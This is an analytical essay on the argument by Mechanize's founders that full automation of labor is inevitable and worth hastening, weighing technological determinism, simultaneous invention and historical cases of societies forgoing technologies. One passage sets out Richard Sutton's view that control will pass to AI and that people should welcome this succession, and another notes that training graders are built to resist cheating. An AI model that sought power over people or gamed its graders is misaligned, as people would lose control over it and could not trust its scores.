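# The inevitability argument for accelerating the full automation of labor

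## The argument and the people who make it

The inevitability argument for accelerating the full automation of labor is roughly that machines will take over human work whatever anyone decides, so making it happen sooner does little harm and much good. Full automation means that machines both can and do perform virtually all the work people are now paid for.

The best-known version comes from the founders of Mechanize, a San Francisco startup that makes training material for AI. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that developers like them face a false choice between building AI agents that do whole jobs (substitution) and building tools that help people do those jobs (augmentation), because somebody will build the agents regardless. The only real choice, they say, is "whether to hasten this technological revolution ourselves, or to wait for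 others" to start it. They end the essay by inviting software engineers to apply for a job.

The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) has many meanings. Here it means AI that can substitute for human workers in all labor tasks. A society could have AGI for years before full automation, because full automation also requires employers and customers to put the machines to work.

### Mechanize and its founders

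Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil all worked at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do and studies where the technology is heading. Besiroglu co-founded it in 2022. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2025 that he had been doing research at MIT, where bureaucracy made it hard to hire people or expand a project, and that he and Jaime Sevilla decided to start their own organization instead. Besiroglu had come across Erdil, then a computer science undergraduate in Ankara, on a chat server for the forecasting site Metaculus, and later hired him. Epoch AI lists Erdil and Barnett as former employees in its notes to a podcast where they discuss when AGI will arrive, and says Barnett has a computer science degree from Berkeley.

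Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil announced their company on 17 April 2025. They wrote in *Mechanize, Inc* (2025) that its purpose was to produce what AI developers would need for "the full automation of the economy", and to get there "as soon as possible". They measured the market by total wages, about $18 trillion a year in the United States and around $60 trillion worldwide. Their investors included former GitHub head Nat Friedman, Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe, and Patel.

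Mechanize sells simulated work environments for training AI agents. These agents learn partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. This requires tasks and a reliable way to score them. According to The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (2026), each of Mechanize's environments contains written instructions for the task, the code of a working program for the agent to work on, and a grader that checks whether the agent succeeded. One engineer takes about a week to build an environment and spends most of that time making the grader fair, consistent and hard to cheat. The company began with software because code is comparatively easy to grade.

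People who worry about AI reacted badly to the launch, partly because the founders had come from Epoch AI. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor (Dyos, *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, 2025), and other people online asked whether Epoch AI's research had been feeding AI development all along. Zvi Mowshowitz collected some more considered reactions in *You Better Mechanize*. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, thought that automating the economy at top speed with no plan for keeping people from losing power was about as unwise as rushing to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in nearly every domain) with no plan for alignment. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, expected a huge loss for most people. He also remarked that many of the world's biggest companies were already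 pursuing the same goal, which is consistent with the founders' argument.

Not everyone felt let down. Tao Lin, who had talked with the three over several years, said they had never seemed opposed to acceleration, meaning action that makes a technology arrive earlier than it otherwise would. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, welcomed the company as a step toward specialized AI and away from general superintelligence. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that he had rarely heard a company pitch a less specialized product. Ngo's view seems more convincing, because the founders had promised agents that could complete long tasks without clear criteria for success, coordinate with others and change priorities when interrupted, and those abilities seem useful in almost any job.

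A New York Times reporter also commented on the founders' candor. In a June 2025 article, which The Star carried as *This AI company wants to take your job*, the reporter recalled that most technology executives used to have "the decency to lie" about replacing workers and talked about augmenting them.

In 2026 the company stayed small and worked mostly on code. It raised $9.1 million in April at a valuation of $500 million, according to ifeng's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026). In May it released GBA Eval, a test that gives an AI agent 24 hours to write a program that imitates the Game Boy Advance games console from scratch. The company's website still described its long-term goal as "the full automation of valuable work across the economy", according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026).

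That August, Business Insider reported that Google was negotiating a deal worth more than $1.5 billion. Google would hire some of the roughly 35 staff and take a non-exclusive licence to the technology, and Mechanize would remain independent. By 12 September the deal was complete, according to Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026). Besiroglu, who had written that one can either hasten automation or wait for others to do it, had been at Google DeepMind since August. More than ten engineers had reportedly followed him, while Mechanize continued under a new chief executive.

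### The five premises

Barnett and his co-authors do not number their premises. Set out in order, the argument has five, followed by a conclusion:

1. Technology follows a largely fixed course.
2. Societies cannot forgo a technology that gives quick, overwhelming advantages to those who adopt it.
3. AI that replaces workers will outcompete AI that assists them.
4. So one's own choice affects only the date at which full automation arrives.
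5. An earlier date is better than a later one.

Therefore, anyone in a position to hasten full automation should do so.

Most of the essay is about the first three premises. Premise 1 is a form of technological determinism, the view that people's choices barely affect the course of technology. Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop, rather than to a ship's captain, as many people do. Their reason is the tech tree, in which each invention depends on certain earlier ones. They argue that people discover this tree rather than design it, and point to inventions that several people made at the same time and to civilizations that developed alike without contact. They qualify the claim with "to a first approximation", but it is still broad, since it covers which technologies humanity will develop, in what order, and "in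 roughly the same way".

To defend premise 2, they have to explain why societies seem to have turned down some technologies. They argue that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, oil and gas do nearly the same job for nearly the same price, and that human cloning would take at least decades to give anyone a competitive edge. They think the proper test is a technology that has no substitute and brings quick benefits, such as nuclear weapons. AI meets both conditions in their view, because it could raise productivity in almost every line of work, and a country that refused it would quickly fall far behind. Their conclusion is narrower than the essay's title suggests. They accept that a society may be able to delay such a technology or regulate its use, and deny only that it can do without the technology entirely.

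Premise 3 is meant to rule out the possibility that a country could accept all this and still adopt only the kind of AI that helps workers. The founders give the example of cleaning rooms. A person with a vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, so the number of clean rooms depends on the number of people. A robot that works without a person removes that limit, because a manufacturer can build a thousand robots for a thousand rooms. The founders grant that AI will assist workers in the short run, while its abilities remain limited. In the long run, they write, AI that fully replaces workers will "likely be far more competitive", so they conclude that its creation is inevitable. But a likely competitive advantage does not make its creation inevitable, and they give no further argument for that step.

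Premise 4 has no section of its own in the essay. It rests on the image of the stream and the opening remark about the only real choice, and it goes well beyond the earlier premises. If premises 1 to 3 are true, machines able to do every job will eventually exist and will outcompete tools that only assist workers. It doesn't follow that the date is the only thing left open. Who owns the machines, how reliably they do what people want and what the law allows them to do could still depend on what people choose beforehand. The founders can rule that out only if the phrase "in roughly the same way" covers all of these, but their evidence is about which inventions appear and when.

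Premise 5 gets a short section at the end. The founders expect material abundance and cures that would greatly lengthen the lives of people now living, and they mention control over one's own moods and a greater capacity for joy. They say these gains "will likely far exceed the costs", but they don't examine those costs. The only reason for delay they discuss is the wish to keep human labor relevant. They do not mention existential risk (the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future), although it was the main worry of many people who had criticized the company six months earlier.

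The claim that hastening automation does little harm therefore needs a separate argument. Barnett has defended it in online forum posts, arguing that faster AI would bring large benefits sooner to people alive today, and that nobody can point to predictable long-term harms big enough to outweigh them. His co-founders hold a similar view. When Patel asked why speed should matter if it lowered the chance of a good outcome, Besiroglu answered that it was unclear whether speed had that effect. Erdil agreed, and added that researchers who paused AI and studied safety for years with the same computing power would not learn much. He thought that if speed makes no difference to the danger, people may as well have the benefits a year earlier.

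Inevitability matters very little to this second line of reasoning. If faster AI is good on balance, it is worth hastening even if humanity could avoid full automation. If it is bad on balance, the fact that it would come eventually doesn't make hastening it good, and at most limits how much harm one can do. The founders can use inevitability to answer one accusation, that they are bringing about something that otherwise need never happen. The positive case for speed depends on premise 5 and the claim about harm.

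### When the founders expect it

Although Erdil and Besiroglu set out to automate all work as soon as possible, in 2025 they thought full automation was fairly distant. Patel asked them when AI would be able to replace a remote worker completely, and Erdil said around 2045, for "literally everything" that people can do remotely. Besiroglu's estimate was five years or 20% sooner, which gives 2040 or 2041. Even that would fall short of full automation, because it leaves out physical work and because AI may be able to do a job without being used to do it.

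They based these dates on trends in computing power. Besiroglu said that the computation used to train the largest models had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten) over the previous ten years. A major new ability had appeared about once every three years, or once per three orders of magnitude: first complex games, then language, then abstract reasoning, coding and perhaps mathematics. He saw room for only three or four more orders of magnitude before the chips, power plants and data centers took up a sizable share of world output. At the old rate, that would allow about one more major ability, but he thought several might still be missing, including coherence over very long tasks and the capacity to act independently. Erdil added that people underestimate how much a job involves. Travel agents book flights but spend most of their time on other things, so an AI that books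 flights has not replaced them.

Zvi found this unconvincing. He objected that developers keep getting more out of the same amount of computation, and that AI was already speeding up their work. He also doubted that an AI able to do most of a job would remain unable to do the rest for long, since an AI that is good at some parts is probably getting good at the others.

The founders' inevitability claim would hold even if full automation came several decades earlier or later, but the timing matters to their argument for accelerating it. Zvi reasoned that if superintelligence is far off, automating ordinary work mostly brings ordinary benefits, and speeding it up could make sense, but if superintelligence is near, automating that work leaves less time to prepare. The claim that hastening automation does little harm is therefore much easier to hold for someone who expects the complete remote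 worker in the 2040s than for someone who expects it in a few years.

### Other versions

Long before Mechanize existed, others argued that AI is unstoppable, and most of them did not conclude that people should hurry it along. The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted in a 1993 essay, "The Coming Technological Singularity", that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". His reasoning was close to premise 2. He argued that every advance in automation gives such a competitive advantage that a country which bans it only ensures that someone else gets it first. But Vinge counted human extinction among the possible results, and he rejected premise 4. He thought people could still set the initial conditions and make the outcome less hostile to them. One way he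 favored was to amplify human intelligence with computers, which is the augmentation that Barnett and his colleagues regard as a dead end.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, focuses more on who will control the world than on the automation of labor. In talks and interviews since 2023, he has argued that humanity has no single authority that could set a course and enforce it, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, and that they won't stop at the human level. He also argues that the most intelligent beings tend to gain resources and power over time, so he expects control to pass to AI or to AI-enhanced humans. He calls this succession and thinks people should prepare for it and welcome it. The Mechanize founders promise longer and richer lives to people alive today, whereas Sutton suggests that people might see the machines as their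 offspring and take pride in them. A reader could accept one of these reasons for welcoming the change and reject the other.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts much of the inevitability claim but draws a different lesson from it. In "The Adolescence of Technology", a January 2026 essay, he argues that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, is untenable. He reasons that the method for building it is too simple, that if one company held back, others would get there almost as fast, and that if all the companies in democracies held back, authoritarian countries would carry on. Most of the essay is about AI's dangers and what to do about them. He wants democracies to keep advanced chips from their authoritarian rivals so that developers in democratic countries can build more carefully. That advice makes sense only if how AI arrives and who builds it first are still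 undecided, which premise 4 denies.

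## Whether technology follows a fixed course

The first premise of the inevitability argument is that technology follows a largely fixed course. Whether this is true depends on which features of the course are fixed. People who call a technology inevitable can mean at least five things:

1. It will exist at some time.
2. It will take a particular form.
3. It will come in a particular order relative to other technologies.
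4. It will come at a particular date.
5. It will come if people keep trying.

One can accept some of these claims and reject others. Someone could think the telephone was bound to be invented without thinking that it had to use copper wire, come before the light bulb or appear in the 1870s.

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposed the technological completion conjecture. It holds that unless scientific and technological effort more or less ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, where "possible" means consistent with physical laws and material constraints. He reasoned that neglecting a line of research doesn't close it off, because researchers may reach the same capability by an indirect route, or general progress may make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.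 Bostrom did not treat the conjecture as certain. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach however long people tried, or people might never get around to developing some technology even if general research continued.

The conjecture is much weaker than premise 1. It is about capabilities, and quite different technologies can often provide the same capability. It sets no date, and Bostrom accepted that research funding could make some capabilities arrive sooner. He also pointed out that having a capability doesn't mean using it. If the conjecture is true and AGI is possible, people will someday be able to build it if they keep doing research, but full automation need not follow.

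Premise 1 needs more than this, since Barnett and colleagues mean it to cover the order in which technologies arrive and the form they take, as well as whether they arrive at all. They don't claim that the date is fixed, and they can't, because they want to change it. But the order of technologies depends on their dates. Suppose two technologies don't depend on each other and would arrive five years apart. Bringing the later one forward by six years without moving the other would reverse their order. The tech tree prevents this only where one invention requires the other, as the telescope requires ground lenses.

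Luke Drago makes much the same objection in *Technocalvinism*, his reply to the founders. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, a startup working on AI that serves individual users, so he also has a product to promote. He gives the example of computer security, where in principle nothing forces people to invent tools for attacking computers before tools for defending them. Speeding up protective or beneficial technologies relative to dangerous ones is known as differential technological development. Drago is right that the tech tree allows this, and the founders can't easily deny it, since they think people can change when at least one technology arrives.

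### Simultaneous invention

The founders' main evidence for a fixed course is that different people often invent the same thing at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminum by dissolving aluminum oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran their jet engines about a month apart in 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for almost identical telephones.

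According to (Roughly) Daily (2025), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas documented 150 cases in 1922 of people independently making the same discovery, and the sociologist Robert Merton found 261 in 1961. Merton also noticed that more than one person had independently discovered this pattern.

In *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961), Merton argued that independent multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries made only once (singletons) need a special explanation. He thought most singletons would have been multiples if the first discovery hadn't led others to stop looking. Once Darwin had published, for example, nobody else had much reason to discover natural selection. Merton also argued from how much scientists care about being first, since they would have less reason to worry if nobody else was likely to make the same discovery. The historian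 John Hedley Brooke counts this among his more plausible arguments.

These cases are good evidence that people who start from the same knowledge often take the same next step. They are much weaker evidence about how often this happens, because a list of multiples leaves out inventions that only one person made and everything nobody found. *How common is independent discovery?*, by Matt Clancy, reviews studies that tried to count more systematically. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to their current project. If they were on average halfway through, about 2.5% of projects would end that way. Structural biologists register almost every protein structure they work out in a shared database before publication, so researchers can see when two teams were working on the same one. This happened for 2.9% of proteins. Double inventions seem even rarer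 among patents. Between 1998 and 2014, US officials decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first. Even if every dispute was about a real double invention, they affected only about 0.02% of successful applications.

Clancy used these rates to estimate what happens when someone drops an idea. If the chance that somebody else publishes it is 2–3% a year, the chance that nobody has done so after 20 years is 54–67%. He warns that the yearly chance may rise or fall as a field develops, and that the calculation treats all ideas alike. The second warning matters for AI because Clancy concludes overall that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big. A machine that can do any job is clearly a big idea, and many well-funded groups are trying to build one. The low average rates are therefore evidence against the claim that technology in general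 follows a fixed course, but much weaker evidence against the claim that somebody will build AGI.

### How chance can produce multiples

Simultaneous inventions can be common even if no particular invention is bound to happen. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price made this point in 1963 by comparing discoveries to apples on a tree and researchers to blindfolded pickers who each reach for an apple at random. Some apples end up with several hands on them, some with one and some with none.

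The Poisson distribution describes such a situation. If each possible finding has on average μ discoverers in some period, the probability that exactly *k* people discover it is

P(*k*) = μ^*k* · e^(−μ) / *k*!

If possible findings have an average of one discoverer each, the probability that nobody makes a given finding is e^(−1), or 37%. The probability that exactly one person makes it is also 37%, and the probability that two or more people do is 26%. Results for some other averages follow.

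| Average number of discoverers (μ) | Found by nobody | Found once | Found more than once | Multiples as a share of findings made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% | 23% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% | 69% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |

When the average number of discoverers per possible finding is one, people miss more than a third of what they could have found. A historian who looked only at the findings people had made would see that 42% were made independently by more than one person, and might conclude that discoveries happen once conditions are right.

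The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton summarizes several tests of this model in *Select Publication Abstracts*. In 1978 he found that a Poisson distribution could predict almost all the variation in how many discoveries on the lists compiled by Merton and by Ogburn and Thomas had two discoverers, three, and so on. In 1979 he analyzed 579 multiples and found the most support for chance, then for the theory that the spirit of the age produces discoveries. A 1986 analysis put the probability that nobody makes a given discovery at over one third, which corresponds to an average of fewer than 1.1 discoverers. Simonton concluded that scientific and technological progress is "to a large measure indeterminate". He thought the results counted equally against the theory that progress depends on great geniuses.

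However, the lists contain only multiples, so the number of discoveries that nobody made has to be extrapolated from the number that two, three or four people made. Simonton's own simulations show how uncertain this extrapolation is. He built six models with different assumptions, for example about whether researchers hear of each other's successes and failures. All six produced the same pattern of multiples but different numbers of discoveries that nobody made. So the Poisson model shows that many multiples are compatible with many missed discoveries, but not that many discoveries were missed.

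A defender of premise 1 can also reply that a gap in one period may be filled in the next. In the model, if the average stays at one discoverer per period, the share of findings that nobody has made falls from 37% after one period to 14% after two and 5% after three, so most discoveries are nearly certain in the long run. But a defender who makes this reply gives up any fixed date and much of the fixed order, because chance determines which findings come in the first period and which in the third.

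The average may also fall, since researchers who take one path can lose interest in the others. Clancy describes two cases where politics cut scientists off from each other. During the First World War, the share of citations that went to papers from the enemy side fell by 85%, and the two sides' research topics drifted further apart each year. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians built up subfields in which Americans did comparatively little. When contact resumed, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on the kind of problem that had stumped him for 20 years. Both examples come from academic research, where nobody loses a war or a market by neglecting a problem, so one might expect less divergence in technologies with military or commercial value.

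### Aztecs, concrete and eyes

Similar inventions by people who read the same journals can't show that societies with separate histories develop the same technologies. Barnett and colleagues therefore use the example of the Aztecs, whose civilization had developed apart from Europe's for over 10,000 years when Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519. Like the Spanish, the Aztecs had irrigation, terraced fields, cities laid out on a grid, dyed cotton clothing, currency, monumental stone buildings, tax officials, a hereditary nobility and the concept of zero. Barnett and colleagues conclude that the problems societies face often have only one efficient solution.

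The similarities are impressive, but the founders chose them from a longer record. The Spanish also had steel, guns and ocean-going ships, which the Aztecs lacked. The Aztecs might have developed them eventually, but the difference in 1519 helped decide which society conquered the other. Europe also borrowed much of its technology, so it is not a clean test case. The Spanish had zero, for example, because it had reached Europe from India through the Arab world.

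Drago's main counterexample is the wheel, which the founders list among the things that distant civilizations invented independently. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but had no carts, wagons or potter's wheels. The Maya built raised and paved roads, one of them over sixty miles long, and carried goods along them without wheels. A common explanation is that Mesoamericans had no animals suited to pulling carts. Drago replies that people could have pushed carts or wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but used them to carry cargo on their backs rather than to pull carts.

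The Mesoamericans did discover the wheel, so this is a weaker objection to the tech tree than Drago suggests, though a stronger one to the idea that societies adopt whatever is efficient. If carts would have been worth building, whole civilizations passed up an efficient technology for centuries. If they wouldn't have been, because of the terrain or the lack of oxen, then the value of even a basic invention depends on local conditions, and societies in different conditions need not converge. The founders do say that the specifics vary with local circumstances, but wheeled transport seems too important to count as a specific. The llamas add little to the argument, because a llama's ability to pull a cart doesn't show that carts were worthwhile in the Andes.

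Drago also mentions Roman concrete, which people forgot how to make for nearly two thousand years, and a Greek mechanical computer from the second century BC that tracked the heavens and had no equal in complexity until at least the fourteenth century AD. The concrete is poor evidence against Bostrom's conjecture, since builders found other ways to make strong and lasting structures, and Drago says that today's technology is far superior. The Greek device is better evidence, because if technologies "emerge almost spontaneously" once the conditions are in place, as Barnett and colleagues write, it is hard to see why this one vanished for some 1,500 years. A determinist could answer that the conditions included demand for such machines as well as the skill to build them. That may be true, but it would make it much harder to know in advance when the conditions are in place.

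This is close to Drago's most general complaint, that the founders' position is unfalsifiable. He argues that a determinist can always say a missing technology will come later. This is a fair criticism of the bare claim that a technology will exist at some time, since no finite wait could refute it, but not of claims about order and form, which history can contradict. Drago spends several paragraphs trying to contradict those claims. He also argues that the founders can explain away any technology that people declined to develop by saying that it must not have offered a decisive advantage. They could meet this charge by stating beforehand which technologies offer such an advantage. Their test (no good substitute and quick benefits) is a start. The next premise concerns how well that test fits actual bans and restrictions.

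The founders' last parallel is from biology. Vertebrates and cephalopods, the group that includes squid and octopuses, separately evolved eyes with a cornea, a lens, an iris and a retina. Drago answers that evolution also produces great variety, since humans have two eyes and spiders have eight. Insects would be a better example than spiders, because their compound eyes work on a different principle. Sight evolved many times because it is useful, and it took several forms. If technology is similar, people should arrive at the same important capabilities, but not always through the same devices. That fits Bostrom's conjecture better than it fits premise 1.

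### Competition as the cause

Neither the tech tree nor the Aztec comparison explains why people would keep developing new technologies. The political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed an explanation in a 2015 article on technological determinism. He observed that scholars mostly use the term to dismiss other people's claims, and wanted to recover what was useful in it. He treats technological determinism as a family of claims that emphasize autonomy, social shaping, or both. Autonomy is technology's tendency to develop in ways that nobody controls. Social shaping is its tendency to change how people live and organize themselves. Premise 1 is mainly a claim about autonomy.

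Dafoe's explanation is military and economic competition, which works much like natural selection. Some combinations of technology and social organization make a society richer or stronger in war. Societies with these combinations expand, and rivals must copy them or risk defeat or decline. Eventually, the surviving societies resemble each other in whatever matters for wealth and military power. Societies still made choices, but those that chose differently fell behind or changed course, so from a distance technology looks as if it were developing by itself.

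This supports premise 1 better than the tech tree alone, and it fits the founders' remark that economic incentives help determine the future. It also explains one of Drago's counterexamples. He writes that large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never invented the state because societies there did not face the kind of competition that produces states.

If competition makes technology look autonomous, technology should look less autonomous where competition is weak. Dafoe stresses the scale of analysis. Over centuries and across many countries, selection has time to work, and determinist explanations can be correct. Over a few years, or within one company or government, explanations based on people's choices and politics can also be correct. Competition also has little influence on the choice between two designs that perform about equally well, or on features that make no difference to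 wealth or power. Rivals can also reduce the pressure on each other by agreeing on a rule they can enforce.

For AI, this strengthens the broad forecast and weakens the detailed one. Companies and countries compete hard over AI, so a system that does valuable work much more cheaply than people is likely to spread once it exists. Competition doesn't necessarily determine who owns such systems or which of several equally productive designs becomes standard. It also doesn't select for what is good for people. Arms races and sweatshops can spread because those who refuse to take part fall behind, so a technology's success in competition is not by itself a reason to welcome it.

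### Simultaneous invention and speed

The founders offer one piece of evidence specific to AI. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that the computing power needed to train a model at the level of GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, only two years later. This suggests that even the date a technology appears may be nearly fixed once its prerequisites exist.

It is a single case, and people's earlier decisions helped to create the prerequisites. Drago lists some of these decisions. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, although keeping it secret would have been more profitable. Donors who expected no return pledged a billion dollars to found OpenAI. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, although most people there did not expect it to succeed. Drago believes that such choices brought general intelligence decades closer, and cites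 the sharp fall since 2020 in experts' estimates of how long it will take. Those estimates show that progress surprised the experts, but not how much of it would have happened without these choices.

If the founders are right about GPT-4, though, their evidence makes it harder to argue for acceleration, because nobody could have brought GPT-4 forward by more than about two years without also speeding up chip development. The telephone is a more extreme case. Bell and Gray filed with the patent office on the same day, so the world would probably have had a telephone at about the same time even if Bell had never taken an interest in it.

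The more teams there are working on an invention, the more certain it is to be made and the less any one team speeds it up. Suppose each team has a 10% chance per year of succeeding, independently of the others. One team will take ten years on average, and a second cuts the expected wait to five. With ten teams, the expected wait is about one year, and an eleventh shortens it by about a month.

The founders therefore can't both use cases like the telephone to show that full automation is coming anyway and expect to hasten it by much. Mechanize could bring it forward by several years only if few others were close behind, and then the decisions of those few would matter more than premise 1 allows.

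## Whether societies can forgo a powerful technology

A society might decide to do without a technology even if someone is bound to invent it. In Premise 2, Barnett and colleagues deny this for technologies that offer "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages" and have no close substitute, though they accept that a society may be able to delay such a technology or regulate its use.

The premise could mean that somebody will develop the technology, or that no society can do without it. The founders need both claims for AI, because they also say that a nation that refuses AI will quickly fall far behind. History better supports the claim that somebody will develop it.

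### The founders' cases

Regulators and protesters have held back nuclear power in the United States for half a century. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission projected that nuclear plants would supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000. Their share has been about 20% since the late 1980s, as Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts points out in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023). The founders discount this case because people could burn coal and gas instead. They prefer nuclear weapons as a test because no conventional weapon is nearly as destructive. Many countries developed and stockpiled nuclear weapons despite international efforts to stop their spread.

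The founders' other examples of failed control are less relevant because they don't involve a government trying to do without the technology. Catholic monarchies in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries licensed printers and censored books, but they also used the press themselves. The founders count this as a failure because Protestantism grew anyway. It did in much of northern Europe, but Spain and Italy stayed Catholic, so controls on what people printed may have worked better in some places than in others.

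Britain made it illegal to export industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, while its own factories used as much as they could. Smugglers took the designs abroad. This is good evidence that one country can't keep a valuable technology to itself forever, but it has little bearing on whether several countries could agree to forgo one. Even a monopoly can last a long time, as China showed by keeping silk-making secret from the West for centuries, although foreigners would have profited enormously from learning it.

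Encryption is the closest of these cases to AI. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, which had a built-in way for officials to listen in. The founders write that these efforts collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet. But the export rules were much older, and according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), they held back private companies' development and use of encryption until 1996. The rules stopped working once people everywhere could copy the software. People can copy a finished AI model too, but training a leading model takes a huge number of specialized chips, which are much easier to find than a programmer with a laptop.

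### Weapons that countries gave up

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared there would be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. Today there are nine. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs that countries undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. Some weapons were never built, including a bomb proposed by the physicist Edward Teller that would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima.

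A defender of premise 2 can answer that countries such as Germany and Japan rely on American nuclear weapons, which are a close substitute for having their own. That is fair, but it implies that countries with the right allies can prosper without owning the most powerful weapon ever made. A country might likewise do without its own AI developers, although it would probably still use other countries' AI. The nuclear case does support the founders' claim that somebody will develop the technology. None of the first five nuclear powers has given up its arsenal, and the reductions left them with more than enough warheads to destroy each other.

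The case of biological weapons is harder to interpret. A 1972 treaty banned their development, and no country openly has a program. But the Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly continued its program, so governments that want a ban on AI would need a way to check that others comply. The case is also a poor test of premise 2, because biological weapons are hard to aim and control, and the strongest military powers already had nuclear weapons.

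Maas also mentions the Tokugawa shoguns, who restricted firearms in Japan for about 250 years. He calls this a ban, which is probably too strong, since many Japanese kept guns. Still, the country largely stopped developing a technology that had recently decided its civil wars. It could do this because the shoguns had ended those wars and no foreign power was threatening to invade. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan rearmed quickly. This fits the founders' view that competition defeats restraint, but it also suggests that restraint can last for centuries while competition is weak.

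### Cloning, gene editing and mirror life

The founders concede that human cloning looks like a genuine counterexample, but they discount it because its advantages could take centuries to appear and it became feasible only about a generation ago.

Critics of the essay replied that cloning could produce very large numbers of people with the genes of exceptional scientists such as John von Neumann, which would probably be an immense advantage. If cloning became feasible a generation ago, a country that started then would have clones working as researchers by now.

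This objection is strong against the idea that cloning would take centuries to matter, but weaker against the founders' distinction between fast and slow benefits. A government that cloned von Neumann would have to wait at least twenty years for any return, and couldn't be sure of one, because a clone with a different upbringing might have no interest in mathematics. A company that automates a job can start saving money the same year. So the founders are right that cloning doesn't show people can forgo a technology like AI, though it does show they can hold a technology back for a generation, apparently without much coordination. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, notes that many countries have barely pursued cloning or genetic modification of humans, though they have no explicit agreement and either technology might make them more competitive.

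Heritable gene editing, which changes a person's DNA in a way their children can inherit, has a similar history. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. Parents who want to avoid passing on a disease can usually screen embryos instead, so gene editing's most obvious use has a substitute.

A more recent effort aims to prevent the creation of mirror life, meaning cells built from mirror images of the molecules that all known organisms use. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had been working toward mirror cells themselves, warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune defenses of people, animals and plants. They argued against creating such bacteria without strong evidence of safety. They thought the technology was at least ten years away, so they are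 trying to stop it before anyone has it or makes money from it. If they succeed, it will show that researchers can abandon a dangerous project early, but not that companies and governments can give up a profitable one.

### What AI Impacts found

AI Impacts has studied restraint more systematically. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching the literature, then picked promising ones to investigate. Heninger completed three case studies. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* summarizes them and gives rough estimates of the value at stake.

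| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value forgone | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) | Large countries and global organizations | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the necessary experiments |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local protests grew into national movements |
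| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | Drug companies and ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives for COVID-19 | Ethics boards had little reason to approve them |

*What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws several lessons. Social norms are powerful, especially when they back up regulations that officials can enforce. A drug company that broke the rules by infecting volunteers would have risked its standing in medicine as well as a fine. Regulators have an incentive to be cautious because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something good. Scientists have the most influence early on. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers on it grew more than twentyfold in two years.

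The trillions make these cases look like a stronger objection to premise 2 than they are. Premise 2 is about technologies that benefit those who adopt them, and AI Impacts says its biggest doubt is whether the people who held back could have captured much of the value. Releasing its vaccine a month earlier would have saved many lives, but it might not have earned Pfizer much more money. AI Impacts expects companies to capture AI's value more easily than that of nuclear power or geoengineering. It also notes that AI is past the early stage at which a scientific taboo works best.

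The researchers looked for cases of restraint, so their sample can't show how often people forgo a powerful technology. The founders' list has the opposite bias, since it consists mostly of failures. Maas has been compiling a long list of candidate cases of restraint or delay, but even a complete list would not give a success rate unless somebody also counted the times people went ahead.

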